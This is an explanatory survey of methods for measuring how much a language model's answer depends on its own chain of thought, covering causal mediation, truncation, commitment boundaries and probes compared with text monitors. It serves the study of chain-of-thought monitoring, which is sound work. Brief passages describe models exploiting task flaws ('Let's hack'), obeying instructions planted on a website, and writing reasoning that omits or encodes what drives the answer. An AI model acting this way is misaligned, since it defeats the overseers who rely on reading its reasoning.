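# Measuring how much a language model's final answer depends on its own earlier output

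## How can a model's answer depend on text it wrote itself?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, many current models first write anywhere from a few lines to many pages of reasoning, and then give an answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and they call the chain produced in a single run a trace. On many tasks models answer more accurately when they write a chain of thought first, which suggests that the writing helps produce the answer. How much it contributes is harder to determine, because the network may have fixed its answer before writing any reasoning, or the answer may depend on a single number in the middle of the trace. The answer's dependence on the chain of thought is the amount by which the answer, or its probability, changes when something about the chain changes.

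The question matters because people already use chains of thought to oversee models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious or harmful. Some models have made this easy by writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, or by noting that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. In the tests behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. People also rely on chains of thought well outside safety work. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, reviewed 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and found that 244 present them as a way to interpret the model. Among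 the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so. They think this trust is premature, and imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, misclassifies the cyclist as a static sign, and reports "no obstacles ahead" in its chain of thought, leading engineers who believe the report to look for the wrong fault.

Reading a model's chain of thought helps an overseer only if the chain influences what the model does. A chain with no influence on the answer could still describe the model's reasons correctly, but nothing in the computation would ensure that it did. Even a chain that the model needs can omit an important factor, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Faithfulness, meaning how accurately the chain represents the process that produced the answer, is therefore different from dependence. Dependence is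 easier to measure, because an experimenter can change the chain and see whether the answer changes.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes in all the tokens so far and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The program around the network picks one token, usually by a random draw from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces both the reasoning and the answer. Each token the model produces becomes input to later steps, just like the user's text, so the model's earlier output can affect its answer.

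*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the loop to a person working on a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. After a reset, they have to work out any intermediate result again unless they wrote it on the board.

Some of the experiments involve what happens inside the network during a single step. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, the transformer. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that it has learned for that token. A stack of layers then processes the embeddings, and each layer updates the list at every position in the text. The list at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state,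 or activation. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer does two things. A feed-forward network transforms the hidden state at each position separately, without looking at the others. Attention carries information between positions. It consists of several units called heads, and at position i each head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The head then adds to the hidden state at position i the sum

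Σ aᵢⱼ hⱼ W, taken over all j ≤ i,

where hⱼ is the hidden state that the previous layer left at position j and W is a matrix fixed in training. A large weight means that the head takes a lot from that position. Since j never exceeds i, later tokens read earlier ones and never the other way round. When the model produces its answer, attention is the only means by which it can consult the question or the reasoning.

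An attention head in layer 10 reads the output of layer 9, so attention only carries information up through the layers. A late layer's result at one position can reach an early layer at the next position only through the token that the program picks, which is fed back in at the bottom. A computation with more sequential steps than the network has layers must therefore pass through written tokens somewhere. Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. When a task fits within a single pass through the layers, the architecture does not require this, and only an experiment can show whether the model relied on what it wrote.

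### The direct path and the mediated path

Let P stand for the question, together with anything else in the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use these letters, and they make the structure of the problem easy to see. With a small p for probability, the chance that a model writes a given chain and then a given answer is

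p(C, A | P) = p(C | P) × p(A | P, C).

The model generates the chain C from the question P, then the answer A from both. P appears again in the last factor because the question is still in the context when the model generates the answer, and the answer's tokens can attend to it. The question can therefore influence the answer directly (P → A) and indirectly through the chain (P → C → A).

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early and widely used set of experiments on this subject, gives a small example. P is the question "5! equals what?" In the chain C, the model expands the factorial into 1x2x3x4x5, gives the product as 120, and states that the final answer is 120. A is 120.

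The model could have reached the 120 in its answer by two paths. On the direct path, it produces 120 from the question alone, perhaps because it met "5! = 120" many times in training, and the three lines of working make no difference. On the mediated path, it multiplies the numbers while writing C, then copies the result from the line above into the answer. The finished text is the same in both cases, and also when both paths are open and either would have been enough. The text therefore doesn't show which path the model used, even though the reasoning comes before the answer. As Lanham and colleagues put it, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

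To tell the paths apart, someone has to change C while P stays as it is. In the drawing that Lanham and colleagues use to explain their tests, the second line of the chain gives the product as 100, the model carries on from there, and the answer comes out as 100. The question still asks for 5!, so the wrong number can only have arrived through the chain. A model that relied on the direct path would have answered 120 in spite of its own working. (The drawing illustrates the method. What real models do under such edits varies a great deal from task to task.)

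### The word and the hidden states behind it

The mediated path has two parts, and much of the disagreement between methods starts with the difference between them. For example, the token "120" in the second line of the chain influences later text through the word itself, which the network converts to an embedding that is the same wherever "120" appears. It also influences later text through the hidden states that the layers compute at its position, which depend on everything that came before. "120" at the end of a factorial and "120" in a bus timetable start out identical and diverge as soon as attention mixes in the surrounding text. The hidden states can hold information that nobody could get from the word alone, such as traces of the question or a half-finished calculation.

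A model's hidden states can carry much more information than the text it writes. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers. *KV-PRM* (2026) proves, assuming that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, that the vectors attention reads hold more information per position than text. This advantage grows at least in proportion to the length of the vector divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The proof doesn't establish how much of this capacity a model uses on a given problem.

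Levy and colleagues would resist the idea that a model passes forward anything besides the text. Programs that run language models do store these vectors, in the key-value cache, but only to save time. Running the network again on the same tokens produces the same vectors, so the question and the trace together determine every hidden state along the way. An experimenter can still test the hidden states separately by overwriting them and leaving the text alone. In an ordinary run, however, changing a word also changes the hidden states at its position and at later positions that read from it, so an edit to the text always tests the word and its hidden states together.

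A test on text and a test on activations can give different results for the same trace without either being wrong. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B solve 1,319 school arithmetic problems with a chain of thought and recorded its hidden states. Then they told it to answer the same problems directly, without showing any steps, and replaced one hidden state in this second run with one from the recording. Without the transplant, 8.7% of the direct answers were right. For all but six of the problems, at least one transplant led to the right answer, and this held even for most of the problems where the written chain had ended in a wrong one. This criterion is generous, because they tried every token of the trace at every second layer and counted a single success as enough. Depending on the layer, between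 18% and 33% of individual transplants worked. Still, the text of those failed traces showed only a mistaken argument and a mistaken answer, and no edit to it would have revealed that a correct solution was recoverable from the same positions. The transplant test is limited too, because it shows what a hidden state can bring about in another run, which may be something the original run never used.

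A word's own contribution to the answer may also differ from what a human reader takes the word to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), building each new one from those it has already written. The program adds ten to every number when it writes it (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52) and subtracts ten when it reads it back. Each new number depends on the earlier ones, but a reader who takes the written numbers at face value gets all of them wrong. Korbak and colleagues doubt that current models do much of this, because models learn from human writing, which in their view leads them to use words in reasoning roughly as people do. This claim is about present training methods and might not hold under others.

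The kind of text an experimenter has also matters. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, criticize researchers for drawing conclusions from activations, raw traces, provider-written summaries and user-facing explanations as if these were interchangeable. A summary is of little use for measuring dependence, because the model computed its answer from the raw tokens, and an experimenter has to cut or alter those tokens.

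### Measuring a change in the answer

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a process, made to see what effect it has. Examples include deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace and overwriting a hidden state. Observing without intervening that good reasoning tends to accompany right answers doesn't show that the reasoning led to the answers, because the question could cause both.

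The crudest way to score an intervention is to check whether the answer changed, but this misses shifts in probability that leave the answer the same. If deleting a line of reasoning lowers the probability a model gives to 120 from 0.99 to 0.60, the model will probably still answer 120. Researchers therefore often record the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an answer. In this example it falls from −0.01 to −0.51 (in natural logarithms). Logarithms are convenient because the probability of an answer several tokens long is a product with one factor per token, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

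Log-probability follows one answer. To compare the whole spread of possible answers before and after, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)], summed over all answers a.

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it can read its reasoning and 0.5 each when it cannot. The divergence is then about 0.37. With p and q swapped it is about 0.51, so a paper has to state which distribution comes first. Jia and colleagues apply the measure to both paths, computing how far the answer distribution moves when the answer's tokens can no longer attend to C and, separately, when they can no longer attend to P.

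A gradient can be computed without editing the text. It is the rate at which an output, such as the log-probability of the answer, would change if one of the network's input numbers changed by a tiny amount. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the model's sensitivity to each element of the input. A single backward calculation through the network gives the gradient for every token of the question and the chain. But the gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change, such as swapping "120" for "100", which replaces one embedding with another some distance away.

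## What does it mean to say that the answer depends on the reasoning?

Saying that a model's answer depends on its reasoning can mean that the reasoning is enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), that the question adds nothing once the reasoning is known (completeness), or that different reasoning would have led to a different answer (necessity). Jia and colleagues gave these properties their names and define them in terms of the question (P), the reasoning (C) and the answer (A).

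### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Two of the definitions use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains, on average, for someone who has read only the chain. It is zero when the chain settles the answer and one bit when two answers remain equally likely. A chain is sufficient if H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the conditional mutual information

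I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

is close to zero, meaning that reading the question as well removes hardly any further uncertainty. Necessity concerns interventions: a chain is necessary if changing C changes A.

Some invented cases show how each property can hold without the others. Suppose a model copies its answer from a hint in the prompt, "the answer is B", and ignores its own chain of thought, which also argues for B. Another reader could get B from the chain alone, so the chain is sufficient. But altering only the hint changes the model's answer, while altering only the chain does not.

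If a model answers yes or no at random, its chain of reasoning is trivially complete. Knowing the question as well as the chain doesn't help to predict the answer, because nothing does. The chain leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the answer, and changing the chain has no effect on the answer.

As an example of necessity alone, suppose a prompt contains a random digit. The model writes another random digit in the chain, without repeating the one in the prompt, and answers with the last digit of the sum of the two. Changing the digit in the chain always changes the answer. But someone who reads only the chain would find all ten answers equally likely (3.3 bits of uncertainty), and also seeing the prompt would remove all of that uncertainty.

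Jia and colleagues' description of the properties as logically independent is slightly too strong. Under a single probability distribution, I(P; A | C) can't exceed H(A | C), so if the chain determines the answer, the question can't add any information about it. The hint example can satisfy one of sufficiency and completeness without the other because the two tests involve different readers. Jia and colleagues also use different readers in practice. They measure sufficiency with a separate reference model so that the model that wrote the chain isn't used to judge whether the chain is informative.

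Other researchers weigh these properties differently. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define a faithful chain as one that is complete, meaning that the answer is independent of the instruction once the chain is given. A model that answers at random would meet this definition, so their training method also rewards chains that predict the answer. They count information about the instruction as having passed through the chain if it survives in the chain's hidden states, even if no reader could find it in the text, so a chain can be complete by their definition when its text alone is incomplete.

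Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use "incomplete" differently, for a chain that doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. They found that such a hint can still influence the answer partly through the chain, for example by tilting the argument towards the hinted option. If all of the influence went through the chain, the chain would be complete in Jia and colleagues' sense but incomplete in Zaman and Srivastava's.

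### Total, direct and indirect effects

Necessity is a yes-or-no property, but experimenters usually want to know how much of the question's influence on the answer passes through the reasoning and how much bypasses it. Their vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates this with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect their recovery. The drug's total effect includes any effect of the aspirin. Measuring the direct effect requires holding the amount of aspirin fixed, and the result can depend on the amount chosen.

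For a language model, the question takes the place of the drug and the chain of thought takes the place of the aspirin. Let Y(P, C) be a score for the answer, such as its accuracy, when the model has question P and chain C in front of it. The model writes chain C₀ for question P₀ and chain C₁ for question P₁. Averaged over many runs, the effects of switching from P₀ to P₁ are:

- total effect: Y(P₁, C₁) − Y(P₀, C₀)
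- natural direct effect: Y(P₁, C₀) − Y(P₀, C₀)
- natural indirect effect: Y(P₀, C₁) − Y(P₀, C₀)
- controlled direct effect, for a chain c that the experimenter picks: Y(P₁, c) − Y(P₀, c)

The natural effects use chains that the model would write for one of the two questions. They are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but researchers can run the same language model on both questions.

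The list has no controlled indirect effect. Holding the chain fixed blocks the mediated path, but no choice of chain blocks the direct one, and *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) states flatly that "there are no controlled indirect effects". (Blocking the answer's attention to the question does close the direct path. Pearl's counterpart is a rule that keeps employers from learning an applicant's gender.)

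Paul, West and colleagues (2024) report controlled indirect effects in *Making Reasoning Matter*, and the term has remained in use. They call an effect "controlled" when GPT-4 wrote the reasoning chains and "natural" when the tested model wrote its own. One of their questions is "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", which GPT-4 altered by replacing Vulcan with Neptune. For the indirect effect, they keep the Vulcan question but supply the chain about Neptune, which concludes that Poseidon and Neptune share similar roles. For the direct effect, they ask about Neptune but supply the chain about Vulcan. They measure each effect as the drop in accuracy.

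The result can reverse depending on which model wrote the chain. On StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that includes this one, ChatGPT lost 15.3 percentage points when Paul and colleagues swapped the chain and 9.1 when they swapped the question, so its answers seemed to depend more on the reasoning than on the question. With chains written by GPT-4, the losses were 2.6 and 13.6 points, so the answers seemed to depend more on the question.

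A small indirect effect can also have more than one explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, swapping the chain of thought lowered ChatGPT's score by 56.3 points and GPT-4's by only 21.0. Paul and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that GPT-4 often treated the swapped steps as mistakes and then wrote correct ones. Its answer came from this new reasoning, but was counted in the experiment as a failure to use reasoning at all.

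### One trace, or all the traces a model could have written

Because GPT-4 tends to write new steps, an experimenter who edits a trace must choose whether to keep the text after the edit unchanged or let the model write it again.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one sentence from a finished trace, keep the later words unchanged, and compute the probability of the remaining text, including the answer, without that sentence. The model generates no new text, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of sentences. Wei and colleagues call these effects local because they concern one specific trace that a user might have read.

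Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, consider a single trace inadequate for causal claims because the model could have written many different traces for the same question. To find out how a sentence shifts the distribution of outcomes, they have the model rewrite everything from that sentence onward many times. This is called resampling, and each new continuation is a rollout.

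The two approaches can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic slip, writes "Let me check that", finds the slip and states the corrected total. Deleting "Let me check that" from the finished trace has almost no effect, because the corrected total is still there to copy. If the model has to continue from that point without the sentence, it may never check, and may give the wrong total as its answer. By contrast, deleting the corrected total from the finished trace may leave the model with nothing to copy, but a model that continues freely from that point will probably work it out again. Macar and colleagues found that reasoning models often bring back an idea that has been removed.

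Regenerating the text adds a complication because every later step involves new random choices. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) analyzes a made-up AI agent process with four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The steps are, in order, an idle step, a document retrieval, another idle step and an action. The idle steps have no effect on anything else. The retrieval is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1. The action copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and action values.

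Suppose both produced 1 in a run, so the outcome was 1. If Mahale redraws the retrieval and everything after it, the expected outcome falls to 0.5. It also falls to 0.5 if he redraws the first idle step and everything after it, because the retrieval is among the steps he redraws. The idle step gets the same score as the decisive one because the method compares many new runs with the single run that happened. Macar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two sets of rollouts, one that keeps the original sentence and one that replaces it.

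Mahale's solution is to replay the later steps with the random numbers of the original run. The idle steps then score exactly zero, and the retrieval scores −0.5. However, in about one run in ten, the action reverses the retrieved value, and the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval produced. The retrieval scores zero in those runs because its direct effect, which is 0.25 in size when the action is held fixed, is cancelled by its effect through the action. Resampling also gives a score of zero if a model writes the same sentence on every redraw, however heavily the answer relies on that sentence.

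### An invented example with a known mechanism

Even without random choices or later steps, reasonable measures can disagree. The following example is invented, so the mechanism is known exactly. A model chooses between two answers, and the probability of the one it favors is

sigmoid(3p + 5c), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the strength of the evidence from the question and c the strength of the evidence from the chain. Positive values favor the answer, negative values count against it, and zero means no evidence. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability and flattens out near 0 and 1. In the original run p = c = 1, so the answer has probability sigmoid(8), or 0.9997.

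| Measure | Result | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the chain (c = 0) | Probability 0.953; the answer stands | The model doesn't need the chain |
| Reverse the chain (c = −1) | Probability 0.119; the answer flips | The chain decides the answer |
| Slope of the answer's log-probability in c | About 0.0017 | The answer hardly responds to the chain |
| The chain's share of the total slope | 5/8 | The chain matters more than the question |

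All four results are correct. Deletion removes the chain's evidence and leaves the question's evidence unopposed, while reversal replaces the chain's evidence with opposing evidence that outweighs the question's. The slope describes a very small change at a point where the sigmoid is almost flat. Extending it to c = −1 would predict that the log-probability falls by 0.003, but it actually falls by 2.13. The flatness shrinks the slopes in p and c by the same factor, so their ratio still reflects the weights 3 and 5. That ratio shows which source has more weight, but not whether either could be removed without changing the answer.

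### When the question and the chain would each have been enough

Deleting the question's evidence in the same example (p = 0, c = 1) leaves a probability of 0.993. Neither deletion alone changes the answer, but deleting both sources lowers the probability to 0.5. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with a standard case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

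Mueller recommends removing causes in combination and adding them where they were absent. In the invented example, adding the chain's evidence to a blank start raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.993, although removing it from the full run barely changed it. This increase of 0.493 is Pearl's natural indirect effect for a switch from a neutral question, with p = c = 0, to the real one. The natural direct effect is 0.453, and the total effect is 0.4997. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems, but here they add up to nearly twice the total. Dividing either one by the total to get "the chain's share" would therefore be a mistake.

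Preemption is a related case in which one cause produces the effect, but another would have produced it if the first had been absent. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model might likewise copy its answer from the chain when there is one, and otherwise work out the same answer from the question. Deleting the chain would then leave the answer unchanged even though the chain had produced it. An unchanged answer after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use its reasoning.

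The same problem occurs among the steps of a single trace. If a model states a result, checks it and states it again, deleting either statement can leave the answer unchanged as long as the other stays. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, note that interchangeable steps can each score near zero when deleted one at a time, even if the answer needs at least one of them. They therefore keep deleting steps from the same trace until no further single deletion would preserve the answer. Across six sets of reasoning problems, this removed 46% of the steps on average and kept the original answer in 86% of cases. The removed steps included backups for other steps as well as restatements and asides that may never have supported the answer, and deletion does not distinguish between the two kinds.

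## What does cutting the reasoning short show?

The simplest way to remove part of a trace is to cut everything after some point and ask the model to answer from what is left. This is truncation, also called early answering or forced answering. The model wrote all the remaining text, so an experimenter doesn't have to write any replacement text and can cut the same trace in many places.

### Early answering

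In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used the method on a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, and the researchers split each chain into sentences. Then they gave the model the question with an empty chain, with the first sentence, the first two, and so on up to the full chain. Each time, they asked for "the single, most likely answer" and recorded the probability of each option.

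They then plotted how much of the chain they had kept against how often the answer matched the one given after the full chain. The curve always ends at 100%. If it is already high on the left, the model would have given the same answer after little or no reasoning. The area over the curve (AOC) turns this into one number:

AOC = ∫ (1 − m(f)) df, taken from f = 0 to f = 1,

where m(f) is the match rate when the model sees a fraction f of the chain. Suppose that for some four-sentence chains the match rates after zero to four sentences are 40%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. With straight lines between the points, the area over the curve is 0.375. It would be zero if truncation never changed an answer.

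| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic, from a civil-service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
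| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two sentences of the chain. On the three science sets, the full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Lanham and colleagues took a low area as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has reached its conclusion.

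A large area doesn't mean the reasoning helped. On LogiQA the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the area was the second largest of the eight. This can happen when a chain turns right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse.

### The answer with no chain at all

The leftmost point of the curve compares the answer with no chain to the answer with a full one. This comparison needs only two answers per question, so Lanham and colleagues used it to compare models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, answers also stayed the same more often in larger models and on easier sums. They concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks.

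Accuracy alone can produce much of this pattern. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain, so both answers were right, and therefore identical, on at least 92% of the questions, whatever the chain contributed. On AQuA, the two accuracies were 28% and 43%, so at least 15% of the answers had to differ.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often favor a particular letter regardless of the question. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without a chain, but this has nothing to do with how it reasons. To correct for the habit, they computed

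normalized score = S / N,

where S is the share of questions on which the answer is the same with and without a chain, and N is the share on which the model, without a chain, picks the same letter after they shuffle the options. The model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. Now take a model that follows the content of four options. If its answer survives the chain 90% of the time, and it keeps the same letter after shuffling 25% of the time, it scores 0.9/0.25 = 3.6.

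A straight-line fit on accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the score before the correction (R² = 0.025) and 74% of it afterwards. Bentham and colleagues caution against using the score to measure faithfulness, since accurate models would almost automatically be rated unfaithful. Part of the 74% may come from the division itself. An accurate model changes its answer letter when the right option moves, which lowers N and raises the score, while a weak model with a favorite letter has a high N and so a lower score.

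The objection is weaker when the uncorrected score is used to measure dependence. A model that answers a question correctly without its chain does not need the chain for that question, but it may still use the chain when there is one, as in the earlier case of preemption.

In recent tests that removed the chain of reasoning entirely, the final answer's dependence on it ranged from near-total to very small. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that erasing the chain lowers the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that, on 67% of questions, a model trained to forecast events gave the same answer immediately as it did after reasoning, and that reasoning added only 1.9 points of accuracy.

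### The commitment boundary

The chains that Lanham and colleagues cut were four sentences long on average. Today's reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens inside a marked thinking block, so an experimenter closes the block early and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". When this is done at successive points in a single long trace, the answer can switch back and forth several times.

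Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning traces from several open models. With Qwen3-4B, the answer stayed the same throughout 98% of traces when the task was to select a software tool, 59% for multiple-choice questions and 19% for problems with numerical answers. In the numerical traces, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences an average of 3.4 times per trace, so cutting a trace at a single point can record a temporary answer. On average across the tasks, the model wrote another 760 tokens after its last change of answer.

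The most detailed study of this kind is *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, by Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026). They cut reasoning traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it after every sentence. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). At each cut they recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it, measured by the probability of the answer's first token.

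They kept a trace only if the model answered wrongly without it and the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This excluded questions on which the model needed no reasoning and nearly all traces that ended in a wrong answer. They also discarded traces in which two different answers began with the same token, because the confidence measure can't distinguish between them. In one trace, for example, 49 and 420 both began with the token "4". This filter removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

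Let pᵢ be the confidence after sentence i. Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest gain, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Every trace has such a sentence, even if confidence climbs slowly, so finding one doesn't show that the answer formed suddenly. The size of the gain is better evidence. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9).

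The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. In gemma it came after 13–23% of the chain's tokens, depending on the problem set, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its value with no chain and its value with the full chain. Words that suggest doubt, such as "wait" and "but", were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader couldn't use them to tell whether the answer was still undecided.

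The text before the boundary was often a real search. On MATH-500, many gpt-oss-20b traces passed through one or more confident wrong guesses before reaching the final answer. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Different traces for the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong guesses.

Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers on either side of the boundary, using gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. They shifted a random share of the numbers by 1 to 5 and forced a new answer.

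| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations before the boundary | Answer unchanged, alterations after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% of runs | 95% of runs |
| 50% | 27% of runs | 72% of runs |

They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The table supports this less than it appears to, because the two tests differed in more than which numbers were altered. When they altered numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so no later text could help the model recover, but when they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier text intact. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The later text evidently still affects the answer, at least when it contradicts what came before.

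### Easy and hard questions

A forced answer shows what the model would answer at a given point, but not whether someone reading the trace could have known. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with what a reader could tell from the trace, in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. It used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond.

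They predicted the model's final answer from partial traces in three ways. The first was forced answering. The second was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's hidden states. The probe combined states from the whole partial trace and was right 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux, while a probe that read one position at a time was right only 32% of the time. The third was a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the text so far and named the answer the text suggested, or replied "N/A".

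On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor's accuracy caught up only as the text went on. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and rose together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

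They describe reasoning as performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer over 90% confidence as soon as the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer that was right for Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3.

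The monitor's instructions probably widened the gap. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so it was bound to lag behind a probe that always outputs an option. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they alone don't explain why the gap was so much larger on the easy ones.

The probe's confidence can also determine when the model stops reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux, it kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of its tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and saved 50% of tokens. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with "similar accuracy". GPQA-Diamond is the harder benchmark, so saving half the tokens there does not fit neatly with a simple division between performative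 reasoning on easy questions and genuine reasoning on hard ones.

### Did the later text do nothing?

All these experiments show that an answer was available at some point in the trace. *Drop the Act* (2026) treats every step after the correct answer becomes available as performative, but it distinguishes when the answer became available from whether the written steps caused it. Inferring causation from timing can fail in several ways.

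The model may work out a forced answer only when asked for it. The added phrase gives the network a few extra passes to calculate. Suppose a trace has just established that the answer is 17 × 6. A model that can multiply these numbers without writing out the steps will give 102 when asked, even though it had not done the multiplication before the request. Such cases should become more common as models improve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning, measured in human working time, doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject.

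Some models also start reasoning again when they should be answering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies arithmetic on four- and six-digit numbers, excludes these replies because a resumed calculation isn't an answer the model already had. It also distinguishes between giving the correct answer at one cut and continuing to give it at every later cut.

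Forcing can also err in the other direction. Scalena and colleagues point out that the added phrase pushes a model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning. In the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models that Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers fell behind the probe, perhaps because these models handle abrupt stops poorly. A wrong forced answer therefore doesn't prove that the right one was missing from the hidden states.

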